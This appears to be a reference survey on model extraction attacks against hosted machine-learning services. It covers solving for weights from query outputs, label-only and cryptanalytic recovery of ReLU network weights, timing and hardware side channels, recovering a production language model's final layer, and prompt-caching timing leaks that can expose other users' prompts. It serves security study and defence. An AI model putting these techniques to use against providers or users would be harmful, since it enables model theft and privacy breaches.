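# Side-channel leakage in the extraction of hosted machine-learning models

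## Model extraction and the kinds of access an attacker may have

Model extraction means building a copy, or a close approximation, of a machine-learning model that its owner keeps secret. The model typically runs on the owner's servers and answers queries from paying customers. Most research assumes a query-only threat model, in which the attacker is one of those customers and can choose inputs and read the official outputs but sees nothing else.

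Running a model has effects besides the answers it produces. Each response takes a certain amount of time, data moves through caches and memory that other programs may share, and the chip draws power and emits radio waves. Security researchers call such an effect a side channel when it depends on secret information, and since the late 2010s they have used side channels to recover parts of neural networks.

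### Prediction services and their secrets

In machine learning as a service (MLaaS), a provider runs a model on its own machines and sells access to the predictions. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of interface, one for training a model and one for getting predictions from it. The process has changed little since Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) described it in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. A user uploads a data set, the provider trains a model on it, and anyone with permission can then send an input over the web and get a prediction back. A model is "white-box" if users can download it and "black-box" if they can only query it. Some platforms let the model's owner charge other users for each query. Google's minimum price in 2016 was $0.50 per thousand queries.

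Owners guard these models partly because they are expensive to make. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) mentions a 340-million-parameter model that cost about $61,000 per training run, and adds that the search for a good design often costs more than the final run. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) cites an estimate of over $100 million for language models such as GPT-4. Other models lose their usefulness once outsiders understand them. For example, a spammer who knows how a filter classifies messages can write ones that get past it.

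The plainest motive for copying a model is free use. A provider may train a model cheaply and expect to earn the money back on later queries, but that plan fails if a customer can pay for a few thousand answers, build a copy and never pay again. A copy also helps an attacker prepare other attacks, because the attacker can study it to find inputs that fool it and then send those inputs to the original. It may also reveal information about the training data. Tramèr and colleagues point out that some kinds of model incorporate individual training examples, so whoever extracts the model also gets the examples. Jagielski and colleagues divide these motives into theft, where the attacker wants the copy itself, and reconnaissance, where the attacker uses the copy for some further purpose.

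### What counts as a copy

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Layer $i$ takes a list of numbers $a$ and computes

$$f_i(a) = g_i(A^{(i)}a + B^{(i)}),$$

where $g_i$ is a fixed non-linear function and the entries of $A^{(i)}$ and $B^{(i)}$ are numbers that the network learns in training. Strictly speaking $A^{(i)}$ holds the weights and $B^{(i)}$ the biases, but "weights" will cover both from here on. The architecture is everything about the layers apart from those numbers: how many there are, of what type and size, and how they connect. In a classifier the last layer produces the logits, one raw score $z_i$ per class, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

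$$\sigma(z)_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}.$$

A service may return the logits, the probabilities, the few highest probabilities, or only the name of the predicted class (the hard-label setting).

Write $f$ for the secret model and $\hat f$ for the copy. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three goals, from the easiest to the hardest:

- Task accuracy: the copy gives the right answer as often as possible, so the attacker maximises $\Pr[\arg\max \hat f(x) = y]$ over inputs $x$ with true labels $y$.
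- Fidelity: the copy gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong, so the attacker maximises $\Pr[\arg\max \hat f(x) = \arg\max f(x)]$.
- Functional equivalence: $\hat f(x) = f(x)$ for every possible input.

Suppose a spam filter lets through any message with a certain misspelling. A copy built for accuracy should catch those messages, while a copy built for fidelity should let them through. A spammer needs the faithful copy, but someone who just wants a free spam filter is better off with the accurate one.

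Fidelity always depends on which inputs one tests. In an experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small clothing pictures, Jagielski and colleagues found that trained copies matched the original on about 93% of ordinary test images but on only about 60% of inputs made of random values. A high score on natural data is therefore a long way from functional equivalence. Equivalence is also hard to verify: the same paper proves that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even with both sets of weights on the table. (NP-hard problems have no known method that is fast in every case.)

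Recovering the original model's exact parameters is a still harder goal, and queries alone cannot achieve it. Many networks use the non-linear function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$. In such a network, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by some $c > 0$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$ without changing any output. One can also reorder the neurons within a layer. The outputs therefore identify only a family of interchangeable networks.

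An attacker who measures the chip while it multiplies is in a different position, because the chip handles one particular set of numbers. The choice of goal still matters for this attacker. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of attack, and in its simulations, making an approximate copy took orders of magnitude fewer traces (recordings of a side-channel signal, each made during one run of the model) than recovering the exact weights.

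### The extraction experiment

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, turned extraction into a precise experiment. It starts with a public class $\mathcal F$ of possible models, a server that holds one secret member $f$ of that class, and a function $\mathrm{Err}$ that measures how far a copy is from $f$. Then:

1. The attacker chooses an input $x$ and sends it to the server.
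2. The server returns $y = f(x)$.
3. The attacker may repeat this, choosing each new input in the light of earlier answers, up to a total of $q$ queries.
4. The attacker outputs a copy $\hat f$ and succeeds if $\mathrm{Err}(\hat f) \le \varepsilon$.

An attack is an $\varepsilon$-extraction attack of complexity $q$ and confidence $\gamma$ if it succeeds with probability at least $\gamma$ for every $f$ the server might hold. Effort is measured in queries because customers pay by the query.

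The definition does not specify $\mathrm{Err}$, so the same experiment can serve different goals. $\mathrm{Err}$ can be the distance between two lists of weights, or the share of inputs on which the copy and the original disagree. Tramèr and colleagues measure disagreement both on test data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the model's input space.

The set-up also makes a more generous assumption, that the attacker knows $\mathcal F$ from the start. For a neural network, this roughly means knowing the architecture. Real providers need not disclose it, and in 2016 Google did not even disclose which training algorithm its service used. A side channel that reveals only the architecture therefore adds nothing to what the formal attacker already knows, but it may make the rest of the attack possible against a real service.

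Chandrasekaran and colleagues restrict their definition to servers that return only a label, and they call servers that also return confidence values "leaky servers". The term can be confusing because the provider sends these values on purpose. They are part of $y$, so an attacker who uses them is still a query-only attacker. Confidence values do make extraction much easier, and for simple models the attacker can solve equations for the weights.

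### Side channels and the leakage term

A side channel is an unintended observable effect of a computation, such as time, cache use or power draw, that depends on secret values. TechTarget's *What is a side-channel attack?* compares using one to finding out where somebody has driven by measuring the car itself, instead of following it or tracking it by GPS. If the odometer has advanced by 12 kilometres, an observer still doesn't know the destination but can rule out everywhere more than 12 kilometres away.

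The classic cryptographic example is Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996), which showed that careful timing of private-key operations could reveal the key. A simple implementation of RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, works through the secret key bit by bit and performs an extra multiplication whenever the bit is 1. The running time therefore varies with the key, and an attacker who times many operations can work out the key without breaking the mathematics of RSA. This style of attack became known as *side-channel cryptanalysis* with *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers* (2000), which describes it as "cryptanalysis using implementation data". The glossary entry *Side-Channel Attack* from NIST, the US standards institute, still reflects this origin in its reference to leakage from a "physical cryptosystem". The same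 principle can apply to a neural network, with the weights as the secret instead of a key.

To bring side channels into the extraction experiment, one change is enough. In each round the attacker sends $x$ and now receives a pair:

$$y = f(x), \qquad \ell = L(f, x, s).$$

Here $\ell$ is what the attacker observes besides the answer. It may be a single response time or a recording with millions of samples. The state of the machine, $s$, includes what the cache already holds, which other programs are running, and the processor's clock speed. It is needed because the same model can produce different traces for the same input, which is one reason attackers often need many traces. The term $L$ is this reference's own notation and is not part of Chandrasekaran and colleagues' definition. Zhao and colleagues use a similar term, $O(\mathcal M, \mathbf x)$, for the non-functional characteristics of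 a model that some attackers can observe.

The query-only threat model is the case where $L$ is constant, so $\ell$ carries no information. (An $L$ that varied only with $x$ and $s$ would reveal just as little about the model.) Any proof that extraction needs a certain number of queries holds in this case but is not guaranteed to hold outside it. Jagielski and colleagues attach this condition to their own lower bound. They write that functionally equivalent extraction "becomes practical" if the attacker can observe more than inputs and outputs, and they cite an attack that measured a microprocessor's power draw.

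Calling such attacks "practical" overstates what they have achieved. Looking back seven years later, Qaiss and colleagues find that earlier work recovered only a small number of weights, from shallow layers or with the preceding weights already known. They call full recovery of exact weights under realistic conditions an open challenge. If $L$ varies, the guarantee no longer holds, and measurements are needed to determine whether an attacker can still do anything useful.

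Cryptography went through the same adjustment. In *Physically Observable Cryptography*, Micali and Reyzin objected that cryptographic theory considered only abstract computation, so attackers with measuring equipment could break systems that were mathematically impregnable. They proposed a security model that includes what the physical execution reveals.

### Four levels of access

The contents of $L$ depend on the attacker's access. Mohammadi and colleagues divide attackers into those with physical access and those who work remotely. Their remote group includes both someone connecting over the internet and someone running a program on the same processor as the model, so the four levels below separate these cases.

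- A remote customer or network observer can measure how long answers take and, from a point on the connection, the number, size and timing of the encrypted packets.
- A co-tenant, meaning another customer's program on the same physical machine, can tell from delays in its own work which parts of a shared cache or graphics processor the model is using.
- The operator of the host controls the operating system and can follow the model's memory accesses, along with any activity counters and power sensors that software can read.
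- The holder of the physical device can attach probes to record power draw and electromagnetic emission, and can tap the lines between processor and memory.

The levels describe an attacker's position, but an attacker can sometimes obtain a signal associated with one level from another. Mohammadi and colleagues mention a remote attack on cloud FPGAs (chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure) that used a power side channel without physical access to the hardware. A higher level also does not always include the powers of a lower one. Someone who owns a smart camera can put a probe on its chip but may still have no way to run a program on it.

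A co-tenant may or may not have permission to send queries. A co-tenant who is also a customer of the service can choose $x$ and observe how the machine responds. Without an account, the co-tenant can only observe the machine while other people's queries run, so $q = 0$ and the leakage values come from unknown inputs. Some attackers also interfere with the machine, for instance by disturbing its voltage or causing errors in its memory. In these attacks, which Mohammadi and colleagues call active, the attacker manipulates $s$ as well as observing $\ell$.

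### The model, the users' inputs and the weight file

Because the signal $L$ depends on both the model $f$ and the input $x$, it can reveal either, depending largely on what the attacker already knows. In the power-analysis studies that Mohammadi and colleagues review, an attacker who wants the weights feeds the device known inputs and tests guesses about the weights. An attacker who wants the input uses the same statistics to test guesses about the input, and must already know the architecture and the weights.

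Recovering a model's inputs breaches users' privacy, perhaps seriously, but does not give anyone a copy of the model. For example, *Shape and Substance* (2026) demonstrates that an attacker with no access to a model's interface can infer properties of private inputs by observing shared hardware while the model runs locally. This is good evidence that the hardware leaks information, but it provides no evidence that the model's weights leak.

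The word "parameters" is also ambiguous. Some authors use it for the weights, and others for the settings of a layer, such as the size of its filters, which belong to the architecture. Mohammadi and colleagues use it both ways. They credit Cache Telepathy, an attack through a shared processor cache, with recovering "the architecture and parameters" of networks, but their detailed account describes recovering only layer dimensions and connections. Such an attack yields a network of the right shape that the attacker must still train.

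A side-channel attack differs from the theft of a weight file. A thief with a stolen password, or an employee with access to the storage, can copy the file and obtain $f$ exactly, without queries or statistics. Ordinary access control and encryption of stored files protect against this. A side-channel attacker never reads the file and has to infer its contents from the effects of using it. The operator of an ordinary host can read the weights directly from memory, so side channels are useful to an operator only where something blocks that route, such as encrypted memory or a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area meant to keep code and data secret even from the person who runs the machine.

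## What queries alone can and cannot recover

For some models, a customer who only sends inputs and reads answers can recover everything. Logistic regression is the simplest case. This two-class classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}.$$

An attacker who receives $p$ can reverse the last step, because $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+\beta$. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the unknowns $w$ and $\beta$. With $d$ features there are $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ queries are enough if the equations are linearly independent.

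### Solving for the weights

Suppose the secret model has two features, with $w = (2, -1)$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The attacker sends three inputs:

| Input | Probability returned | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 |

The first row gives $\beta = 0.5$. Subtracting that from the other two logits gives the weights, 2 and −1. Rounding the probabilities to two decimal places helps the provider very little here, because the same calculation still gives weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 and a $\beta$ of about 0.49.

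Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on models they had trained on several standard data sets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. They estimated that the attack would cost less than $0.10 at Google's prices. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not the amount of training data, so a model trained on millions of examples may still be copied with a few dozen queries.

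With more than two classes, each query gives one equation per class. The equations are no longer linear, so the attacker searches numerically for weights that reproduce the answers. This also works for small neural networks, but the search can find weights that fit those answers and still differ from the original model on other inputs. For a network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 unknowns, Tramèr and colleagues got 94.3% agreement on random inputs with 1,112 queries and 99.99% with 11,125.

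An attacker can approximate a model using fewer equations than there are unknowns. In one experiment on a face-recognition model with 412,160 unknowns, a system with a tenth as many equations produced a copy whose probabilities were off by about 0.001.

Decision trees need a different method, because their confidence values don't vary smoothly with the input. A tree sorts inputs into leaves, and every input in a leaf gets the same label and confidence value, so the value roughly identifies the leaf. The attacker changes one feature at a time and notes when the value changes, to work out the rules that lead to each leaf. On BigML, a commercial prediction service, this took 1,150 queries for one tree and 4,013 for another. Both copies matched their targets on all tested inputs, although the targets were models that the researchers had set up in their own accounts.

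### Learning from labels alone

The obvious countermeasure is to return only the label. In the two-feature example, the attacker would then learn only whether $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5$ is positive or negative.

This is still enough to find the decision boundary. The label changes between $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$, and the attacker finds the change at $(-0.25, 0)$ by repeatedly testing midpoints. A second search, between $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, finds a change at $(0, 0.5)$. The line through these two points is the boundary. Each query halves the remaining interval, so twenty queries locate each change to within a millionth of the starting distance.

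The attacker cannot recover the overall scale of the weights, because weights of $(4, -2)$ with a constant of 1 would produce the same labels. The attacker can therefore reproduce every label but not the probabilities.

Tramèr and colleagues extended label-only attacks to more complex models and, for several model types, reached over 99% agreement with the target across the input space. For multiclass regression and neural networks, these attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries as equation solving, which shows how much more confidence values reveal than labels alone. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call a server that returns these values a leaky server.

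Label-only extraction can still be cheap. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extracted most of the linear classifiers they tested for $0.09 worth of Amazon queries, which is 900 queries at the price they list. When the server gave random wrong answers at a fixed rate, the cost rose fortyfold to $3.65, still too little to deter anyone who wants the model.

For large networks, attackers usually don't try to solve for the weights. They aim for a copy that is good at the task, which they can get without recovering any of the original weights. They collect inputs, query the target for labels, and train a substitute model on the answers. Distillation of language models applies the same idea on a much larger scale. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier trained on a billion private images, using inputs from a public collection of 1.3 million. They report needing one-sixteenth as many queries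 as earlier methods.

### Limits on what outputs reveal

Queries alone cannot determine some properties of a network, such as the scale of a ReLU neuron's weights or the order of the neurons in a layer, because different values can produce the same outputs. A layer of 16 neurons has about 21 trillion possible orders. The outgoing weights of a dead neuron, one that never activates, could be anything because its output is always zero. An attacker who only wants a working copy does not need to recover any of these properties.

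Other facts about a model affect its outputs, but on so few inputs that finding them takes an impractical number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues prove that for every $k$ there are networks of depth 2 and width $3k$ that take $\Theta(p^k)$ queries to extract, even if the service returns logits. Here $p$ is the number of values each input feature can take, and $\Theta(p^k)$ means the number of queries grows in proportion to $p^k$.

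Three ReLU neurons can produce a spike that is positive at one value of one feature and zero at all the others. With $k$ such spikes and a threshold, the network can output zero unless all $k$ features match a secret combination, which the attacker then has to guess like a password. An 8-bit pixel has $p = 256$ possible values, so with $k = 4$ a network of only 12 hidden neurons requires about $256^4$, or 4.3 billion, queries in the worst case. At Google's 2016 minimum price, that would cost over $2 million.

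This bound applies only to functional equivalence. A copy that always outputs zero would agree with this network on all but one in 4.3 billion combinations, achieving nearly perfect fidelity with no effort. Whether that one error matters depends on what the model is for.

A second bound applies to substitute models. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that random networks of depth $h$ require $\exp(O(h))$ samples to learn, a number that grows exponentially with depth. The proof covers "statistical query" algorithms, which use the data only through noisy averages. These include gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. The result explains why training a substitute may not give high fidelity on a deep network. It doesn't cover methods that solve for the weights directly, and trained networks may be much easier to learn than random ones.

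Simple arithmetic gives a third limit. One million 16-bit weights hold 16 million bits. A label from ten classes carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, so an attacker needs at least

$$\frac{16{,}000{,}000}{3.32} \approx 4.8 \text{ million labels}$$

to pin down an arbitrary set of weights. Allowing for symmetries barely changes the total. If the network had a single layer of 1,000 hidden neurons, reordering would account for about 8,500 bits and rescaling for about 16,000 more.

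The minimum offers little protection, since 4.8 million queries would cost about $2,400 at Google's old price. It drops to 50,000 queries if the service returns ten 32-bit scores per query, which carry up to 320 bits. It also applies only to exact recovery, so an attacker who accepts an approximation may need far fewer queries.

### Treating the network as a cipher

Since 2020, cryptographers have shown that queries can recover the weights of some deep networks almost exactly. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov began this work by arguing that model extraction is a problem in cryptanalysis. A block cipher and a neural network both alternate secret linear steps with public non-linear ones, and in both cases the attacker chooses inputs to expose the secret steps.

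The method relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. The network's output bends only at critical points, which are the points where some neuron switches between active and inactive.

Suppose one neuron contributes $g\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b)$ to the output and switches at the point $X$, while everything else is linear nearby. The attacker takes a small step $\varepsilon$ in some direction $\Delta$, then the opposite step, and combines the outputs:

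$$\frac{f(X+\varepsilon\Delta)+f(X-\varepsilon\Delta)-2f(X)}{\varepsilon} = g\,|w\cdot\Delta|.$$

The linear parts cancel, and the neuron responds to only one of the two steps. Trying one direction per input feature gives the size of each weight, up to the common factor $g$. Combining directions shows which weights have the same sign. These measurements do not show which side of the boundary activates the neuron. In this literature, the weights up to a factor are the neuron's "signature", and the side that activates it is its "sign".

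After recovering the first layer, the attacker can calculate the inputs to the second and repeat the process. The 2020 attack had to find the signs by trying combinations, which limited it to shallow networks. A 2024 attack found them in polynomial time, so the work no longer grew exponentially with the number of neurons. Later work extended practical extraction from three hidden layers to eight, according to *Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

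All of this requires very precise outputs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab et al., 2024) reports that earlier attacks relied on logits with 64-bit precision. Few services return logits that precise.

### Recovering weights from labels

A label does not change when a hidden neuron switches, so the calculation above is impossible in the hard-label setting. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) proposed the first attack that in theory still reaches functional equivalence. They report that extracting a network with 100,000 parameters took several hours on a single processor core. The parameter count overstates the network's complexity. Carlini and colleagues point out that the networks had at most four hidden neurons, so nearly all the parameters must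 have been connections to the input. The attack also had to try every combination of signs.

Carlini and colleagues replaced this search with a geometric method. Their attacker starts from two inputs with different labels and uses binary search to find a point on the decision boundary between them, as in the two-feature example. The attacker then follows the boundary, which is flat until it bends where a hidden neuron switches. At the bend, the attacker measures the orientation of the flat piece on each side. The line or surface where the two pieces meet must lie inside the region where that neuron switches. One bend leaves a single direction undetermined, and a second bend caused by the same neuron usually determines it.

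To find the sign, the attacker moves away from the bend in both directions and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. That distance tends to be shorter on the side where the neuron is active, because an active neuron makes later layers change faster. A single comparison is unreliable, so the attack repeats it at many bends and takes the majority result. If each comparison is right 55% of the time, about 1,000 of them give 99% confidence.

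The target was a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It had 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. The attack recovered all the signs correctly and most weights to at least 18 bits of precision. The researchers estimate that the earlier hard-label attack would have taken $2^{256}$ steps.

However, they did not carry out the whole attack through queries. For each layer, they assumed perfect recovery of all earlier layers. They calculated the boundary's orientation from the model's own formula, which a real attacker doesn't have, and they didn't count the work needed to identify which bends belong to the same neuron. The experiment showed that each component could work, but they left a complete black-box attack to future work.

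The attack also assumes that the target is a fully connected ReLU network of known architecture, running at high numerical precision, and that the attacker can submit any real numbers as input. A service that accepts ordinary image files, with 256 levels per pixel, doesn't allow the tiny input changes the method needs. Other researchers have since adapted cryptanalytic extraction to other activation functions and architectures, but this doesn't remove the attack's remaining assumptions.

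### Disputes and a complete attack

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) soon challenged the claim of polynomial time by examining neurons that are almost always active. Such a neuron rarely switches off, so it rarely bends the decision boundary, and in the paper's experiments the number of queries needed to observe a switch could grow exponentially with depth. If the neuron never switches off, no number of queries is enough. An attacker can ignore a neuron that is always inactive, but one that is always active feeds into every later layer, so leaving it out corrupts the rest of the attack.

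An attacker can work around a ReLU neuron that is always active without recovering it exactly. Such a neuron passes its value on unchanged, so its weights merge with those of the next layer, where the attacker can infer their combined effect. The copy then gives the same answers as the original model as long as the neuron stays active.

Tang and colleagues found that, on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers, the voting method's individual votes were right only 52–57% of the time, and some wrong signs came out with high confidence. Even with a second technique, an attacker would have had to test up to $2^{52}$ combinations to get every sign right on this network, and up to $2^{82}$ on another. The second network had only four hidden layers, the same number as in the original experiment, so depth alone can't explain the failure. The original result stands for the network tested, but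 it does not generalise as well as the phrase "polynomial time" suggests.

Their own method compares the two pieces of boundary that meet at a bend. The vector perpendicular to the piece on the active side tends to be longer, because it includes the neuron's own weights. Combined with the second technique, this method recovered all 512 signs in one network and all 320 in the other. The tests again assumed that the earlier layers were known, as were the target layer's weights except for their signs.

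In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo presented a complete attack on trained networks in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. To their knowledge, it is the first fully black-box hard-label extraction of trained deep ReLU networks. Carlini and colleagues had by then added a black-box demonstration of their own, but on an untrained network with specially constructed weights. Ito, Miura and Todo's method finds signs by reusing the bends already collected, without further queries.

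The targets were four networks trained on handwritten digits or clothing pictures, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 inputs made of random numbers, but these figures do not directly measure agreement on images.

The attack took many queries even though the models were small: about $2^{32.3}$, or 5.3 billion, for a four-layer network and about $2^{36.6}$, or 106 billion, for a six-layer network. At Google's 2016 price, those queries would cost roughly $2.7 million and $53 million, although anyone could train these classifiers on public data. The four-layer network has 13,546 parameters. If each takes 32 bits, the counting bound is about 130,000 labels, so the attack used some 40,000 times the theoretical minimum.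 Better methods may close part of that gap, so the current query counts are a poor guide to future security.

These attacks still start from a known architecture. Shen and colleagues removed that assumption for attackers who can see raw outputs. In their method, the attacker guesses a layer's width, runs part of the weight recovery, and checks for signs that the guess is wrong. For example, if the guess is too large by three, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros. Shen and colleagues report complete extractions on a range of fully connected ReLU networks and conclude that hiding the architecture is not a promising defence. An attacker with precise outputs may therefore not need a side channel to learn the architecture of such networks, though nobody has shown the same for large commercial models.

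### The last layer of a language model

Queries have also recovered part of some commercial language models. At each step such a model computes an internal list of $d$ numbers, $h$, and multiplies it by a final matrix $W$ to get one logit for each of the $v$ tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary:

$$z = Wh.$$

The vocabulary is usually much larger than $d$, so the lists of logits all lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace, whatever the prompts. An attacker who collects more than $d$ of them can measure the dimension of that subspace, which is the model's internal width. The attacker can also recover $W$ from the same data, up to an unknown invertible $d \times d$ matrix $G$, because $Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h)$.

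In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) carried out a query-based attack on OpenAI's models. The interface returned probabilities only for the most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token. By raising one token after another into the visible list, they could reconstruct the full set of logits. They extracted the final layers of two older models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20 and found internal widths of 1,024 and 2,048. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered the width and estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost under $2,000.

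OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The attack depended on combining two features, so a provider can block it by preventing customers from using them together. Even where the attack worked, it recovered only one layer of the model.

### What the lower bounds assume

The lower bounds above hold only for attackers who see nothing but outputs. In the 12-neuron network, for example, almost every query returns zero, so the attacker learns almost nothing from the outputs, but the chip still has to process each input with the secret weights. An attacker who measures the chip while it runs, as in the power-measurement attack CSI NN, might therefore learn something from a query whose output reveals nothing. Similarly, the limit of 3.32 bits per query no longer applies once each query also yields a trace of these measurements. Experiments are needed to determine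 how many useful bits a trace contains.

The bounds are also weak protection against ordinary customers. The $\Theta(p^k)$ theorem applies to networks designed to be hard to extract and the $\exp(O(h))$ result to random ones, and a company's model is normally neither. A worst-case bound rules out an attack that is fast on every network, but not one that is fast on nearly all the networks people use. A provider can test its own model against the known attacks, but even if they fail, a better attack may still succeed.

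## Response times and network traffic

A customer of a prediction service can time every answer with an ordinary clock. Most language models stream their replies, sending out tokens as they generate them, so the customer gets a whole series of times. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on defending such services, breaks down the delay for a reply of $N$ tokens as follows:

$$\text{total delay} = \text{TTFT} + \sum_{i=2}^{N} \text{ITL}_i.$$

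The time to first token (TTFT) consists mostly of queueing and processing the prompt. The inter-token latency, $\text{ITL}_i$, is the gap before the $i$-th token and depends mostly on how fast the model generates text.

An observer on the network, such as an internet provider or the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, can see the timing and size of the packets in other people's encrypted conversations but cannot read their contents. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, adds a roughly constant number of bytes to whatever it encrypts, so longer messages make longer packets.

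### Where differences in time come from

A network's layers run one after another, so their times add up. A fully connected layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs needs $mn$ multiplications, and wider or deeper networks need more of them. The values of the weights normally don't affect the time, because a processor takes as long to multiply by 0.3 as by 0.7. Response time can therefore reveal something about a model's architecture but very little about its weights.

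In some systems the amount of computation also depends on the input. A network with early exits stops as soon as an intermediate layer gives a confident answer, and a service may route easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model. An attacker who sees two clusters of response times for inputs of the same length might suspect such a mechanism and look for the inputs that trigger it. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) mentions an attack that fools a model but doesn't copy it. The attack uses only processing time, which depends on which neurons are active, to craft its inputs.

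Response times also vary because providers use shortcuts to save computing time. Prompt caching reuses work done for earlier prompts, and speculative decoding speeds up the generation of predictable text. The resulting differences mostly reveal information about the provider's software or what users are writing.

### How many timings an attacker needs

Suppose response times vary randomly with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 20$ ms. The average of $n$ independent timings has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes four times as many timings. The error is 2 ms after 100 timings and 1 ms after 400.

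Now suppose the attacker knows that the secret model has one of two architectures, with mean response times of 100 ms and 102 ms. The natural rule is to choose the slower one if the average exceeds 101 ms. For this to be right 97.5% of the time, half the gap $\delta$ between the means must be at least 1.96 standard errors, which gives

$$n \ge \left(\frac{2 \times 1.96\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.4\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

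| Gap between the two means | Timings needed |
|---|---|
| 20 ms | 16 |
| 2 ms | about 1,540 |
| 0.2 ms | about 154,000 |

Even the last row would have cost only about $77 at Google's 2016 minimum price. Systematic error is a bigger problem, because averaging doesn't remove it. If the network adds a constant 5 ms unknown to the attacker, the faster architecture will look like the slower one however many queries the attacker sends. The attacker therefore needs reference timings from similar hardware under similar conditions. Real attackers also usually have to consider more than two candidate architectures, and a deep, narrow network can take as long to run as a shallow, wide one.

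*Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (Duddu, Samanta and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to infer a network's depth from its response times. The researchers timed 100 networks on a server processor and trained a regression model to predict the number of layers. For three test networks with 9, 11 and 13 layers, the model predicted 8.8, 10.15 and 12.8, which the researchers rounded up to the correct numbers. They then used an automated search to find architectures of the right depth and trained them on the targets' answers. These substitutes classified CIFAR-10 images with 85–86% accuracy, compared with 88–90% for the originals.

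The method was less precise than its three correct answers suggest. Its mean squared error was 3.77, so it was typically off by nearly two layers. In the same data, one variant of a 16-layer network took 0.86 seconds, longer than the 0.55 seconds for a variant of a 19-layer network. Duddu and colleagues also ran the targets locally and averaged 20 runs, using a processor counter that excluded other programs. They proposed a formula for handling network delay in a remote attack but did not test it. The experiment revealed a property of the model, but only in the laboratory. It's hard to say how much the timing helped, because there was no comparison with a search that ignored depth.

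### Prompt caching

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, computes vectors called keys and values for each token in a prompt. A server can cache these vectors and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same tokens, which shortens the time to first token. If customers share the cache, a fast response to a prompt suggests that another customer recently sent one that begins the same way.

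In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this behaviour. Each test compared two sets of 250 response times:

- For cache misses, they sent prompts of 5,000 random letters, which were almost certain not to match anything in the cache.
- For possible cache hits, one account sent a random prompt up to 25 times, and a second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending.

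The researchers requested only one token of output, so that the response time equalled the time to first token. They then used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to calculate the probability of a gap at least that large if the provider did no caching. They required this probability to be below $10^{-8}$, with further corrections for repeated tests. Tests on the chat services cost no more than $8.44 each.

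Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of them, including OpenAI, different customers shared a cache. At least five providers made changes after the researchers notified them. A negative result did not rule out caching, since the test found no timing difference at DeepSeek, which documented its caching and reported hits in its responses.

For OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, the researchers published individual timings. In one run of 25 identical requests, six responses took 32–39 ms, seventeen took 76–127 ms, and two took more than 200 ms. The gap is wide enough that one timing can usually distinguish a hit from a miss.

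The timing leak from prompt caching mainly threatens users, although the attacker has to guess most of a prompt before checking whether someone sent it. The researchers tried to recover unknown prompts one token at a time and failed. A single extra cached token made too little difference to the response time, and they couldn't average repeated measurements because sending a guess puts it in the cache, which may make the next response fast.

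The audit also showed that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, assuming it is a transformer, must be decoder-only, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The model produced cache hits for prompts with the same beginning and different endings ($p \approx 10^{-19}$ in the test across organisations). The embedding changed with the ending, so the service was not just returning a stored answer. Stored vectors for the beginning of a prompt stay valid under a new ending in a decoder-only transformer, where each token's vectors depend only on earlier tokens, but not in an encoder, where they depend on all the other tokens.

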